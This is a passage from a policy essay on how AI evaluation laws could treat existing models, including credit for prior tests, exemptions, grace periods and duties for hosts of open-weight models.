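To avoid this, the law could put the duty on the developer and set a final date. If no outside evaluator is free by then, the developer would run the standard tests itself and hand over the full results. Developers would then be evaluating their own models, but only those near the bottom of the list.

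### Models that developers have already tested

Large developers usually test a model before release and publish some of the results. Repeating a good test wastes money and takes up scarce evaluators, which is a reason to give credit for earlier tests. To earn the credit, a developer would have to show that its test covered the same dangers as the legal standard and was run on the version that customers now use, with the same safeguards.

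Test results can go out of date even if a model's name stays the same. In Facchini's experiment, AI models decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. The experiment ran three times over 13 months and used 248,400 queries.

Only one model was still available under its original name after a year. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. The models that replaced the others had the same bias to different degrees. The first audit was still right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

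The experiment measured bias in investment decisions, so it does not show how quickly a test for cyberattack abilities goes out of date. One surviving model is also a very small sample. But a provider can change any model's safety filters or default settings without changing its name, which would also make an earlier safety test less reliable.

A developer could exploit the credit by submitting results from a heavily protected version and then loosening the safeguards, or by reporting only its best results from several rounds of testing. Facchini suggests repeating audits whenever a provider changes the model, instead of at fixed intervals. Credit for a safety test could likewise lapse the next time the model changes. Regulators could also ask for every test result and repeat a sample of the tests.

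### When the law will not pass without an exemption

Companies that already sell a product can often block a law that would affect it. Huber describes how American environmental groups have accepted exemptions to get any law passed at all. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental exemptions, finds that they remove the incentive to cut pollution early but can sometimes be the only mechanism available. However, a law that passes because of an exemption may not be worth passing. The Southern literacy tests also depended on an exemption to win white votes.

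Kaplow similarly notes that relief can win over opponents of bad laws as well as good ones. He adds that losers with political influence are the most likely to get relief. If interest groups expect protection whenever the government withdraws a favour, they will also lobby harder to get the favour in the first place. Once they have an exemption, they have a reason to lobby to extend it.

Developers may not give much support to an exemption for old AI models. Those that sell the old models also make the new ones, so they would still face the rule at their next release. They would save only the cost of testing models that most of them plan to retire soon.

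If the law cannot pass without an exemption, lawmakers can still limit the exemption. For example, a model could lose it after a serious incident, such as helping an attacker break into a hospital's network. That would give the developer a reason to hide the incident or blame the customer's software, so the law could accept reports from customers and outside researchers and punish concealment heavily. Even then, the exemption would end only after someone had been harmed.

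Lawmakers could also pay for the tests instead of waiving them. Kaplow ranks payment above exemption because a government that compensates a company can take a dangerous product off the market at once, whereas an exemption leaves it on sale. The US government set up a fund to help owners of underground tanks who could not afford the upgrades. For AI, a fixed sum per test would stop developers from inflating the bill, and small developers need the money more than large ones.

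### Models that nobody can withdraw

A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this one of the defining features of open-weight risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has released open models and therefore has a stake in the rules.

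Open-weight models are easier to test in one respect, because a government or university can download the weights and run its own tests without the developer's permission. If testers find that one of these models can exploit a weakness in office networks, companies can fix that weakness.

Several groups could still have duties towards an old open-weight model.

| Who | Possible duty | How it could fail |
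|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Test the model, publish the results and offer a safer version | Users keep the old version |
| Websites that share models | Label a model that fails, or remove it | Copies appear on other sites |
| Companies that run the model for customers | Register it, monitor its use and stop offering it if it fails | Customers move to a host abroad |
| Companies that release modified versions | Test their own versions | The modifier is anonymous or abroad |
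| Businesses that build it into products | Follow the rules for the product and pay for harm it causes | Regulators do not know which model is inside |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face is a significant obstacle for casual misusers, but determined ones can still find a copy. Developers can't rely on licence terms either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the licence prohibited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A duty on modifiers would therefore be much easier to enforce against companies than against individuals.

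For open-weight models, it is probably most practical to place any duty on the companies that run them for others. Tse and colleagues note that the largest of these models take more computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune than most individuals have. A commercial host controls its own computers, so it can monitor a model and switch it off just as the developer of a closed model can. Hosts could have the same grace period as those developers. Hostile governments and well-funded criminal groups that run models on their own computers would be subject only to laws against the harm itself, which may be hard to enforce against them.

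A rule for hosts and products would still cover the uses that regulators can find, though some people may see little point in it because it would miss so many copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) answers a similar objection about computer chips already in data centres by pointing to the international phase-outs of leaded petrol and of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Those phase-outs allowed years of transition while new production met stricter standards. The comparison fits chips better than model weights, because weights do not wear out as chips do.

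If open-weight models get lighter treatment, a developer could publish a model's weights shortly before the deadline to escape the duty to withdraw it. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the lighter treatment to models whose weights were public before they announced the bill.

### Comparing the four treatments

A law can delay some duties and impose others immediately. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 gave owners of existing tankers years to switch to double hulls but raised their liability for spills immediately. An AI law could likewise require registration and incident reports for every model from the first day, and give developers six months to evaluate existing models.

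The table compares the four basic treatments for the evaluation duty alone.

| Treatment | Cost to developers and users | Untested risk | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting exemption | None for old models, so newcomers bear the whole cost | High at first, then falls as hosted models retire; remains for open-weight models | Easy: release before the cut-off, then keep the model on sale |
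| Exemption until modified | None until a change counts as substantial, then a full test | As above, but ends earlier for models that change substantially | Easy: avoid large changes, or describe them as small |
| Grace period | One test for each model still on offer at the deadline, with time to plan | High until the deadline, then low for hosted models; private copies of open-weight models remain | Harder: lobby for an extension, or postpone a promised shutdown |
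| No exemption | Highest, because every test falls due at once and some services may stop | Lowest if there are enough evaluators | Hardest through dates, but weak tests or a high computation threshold could still spare old models |
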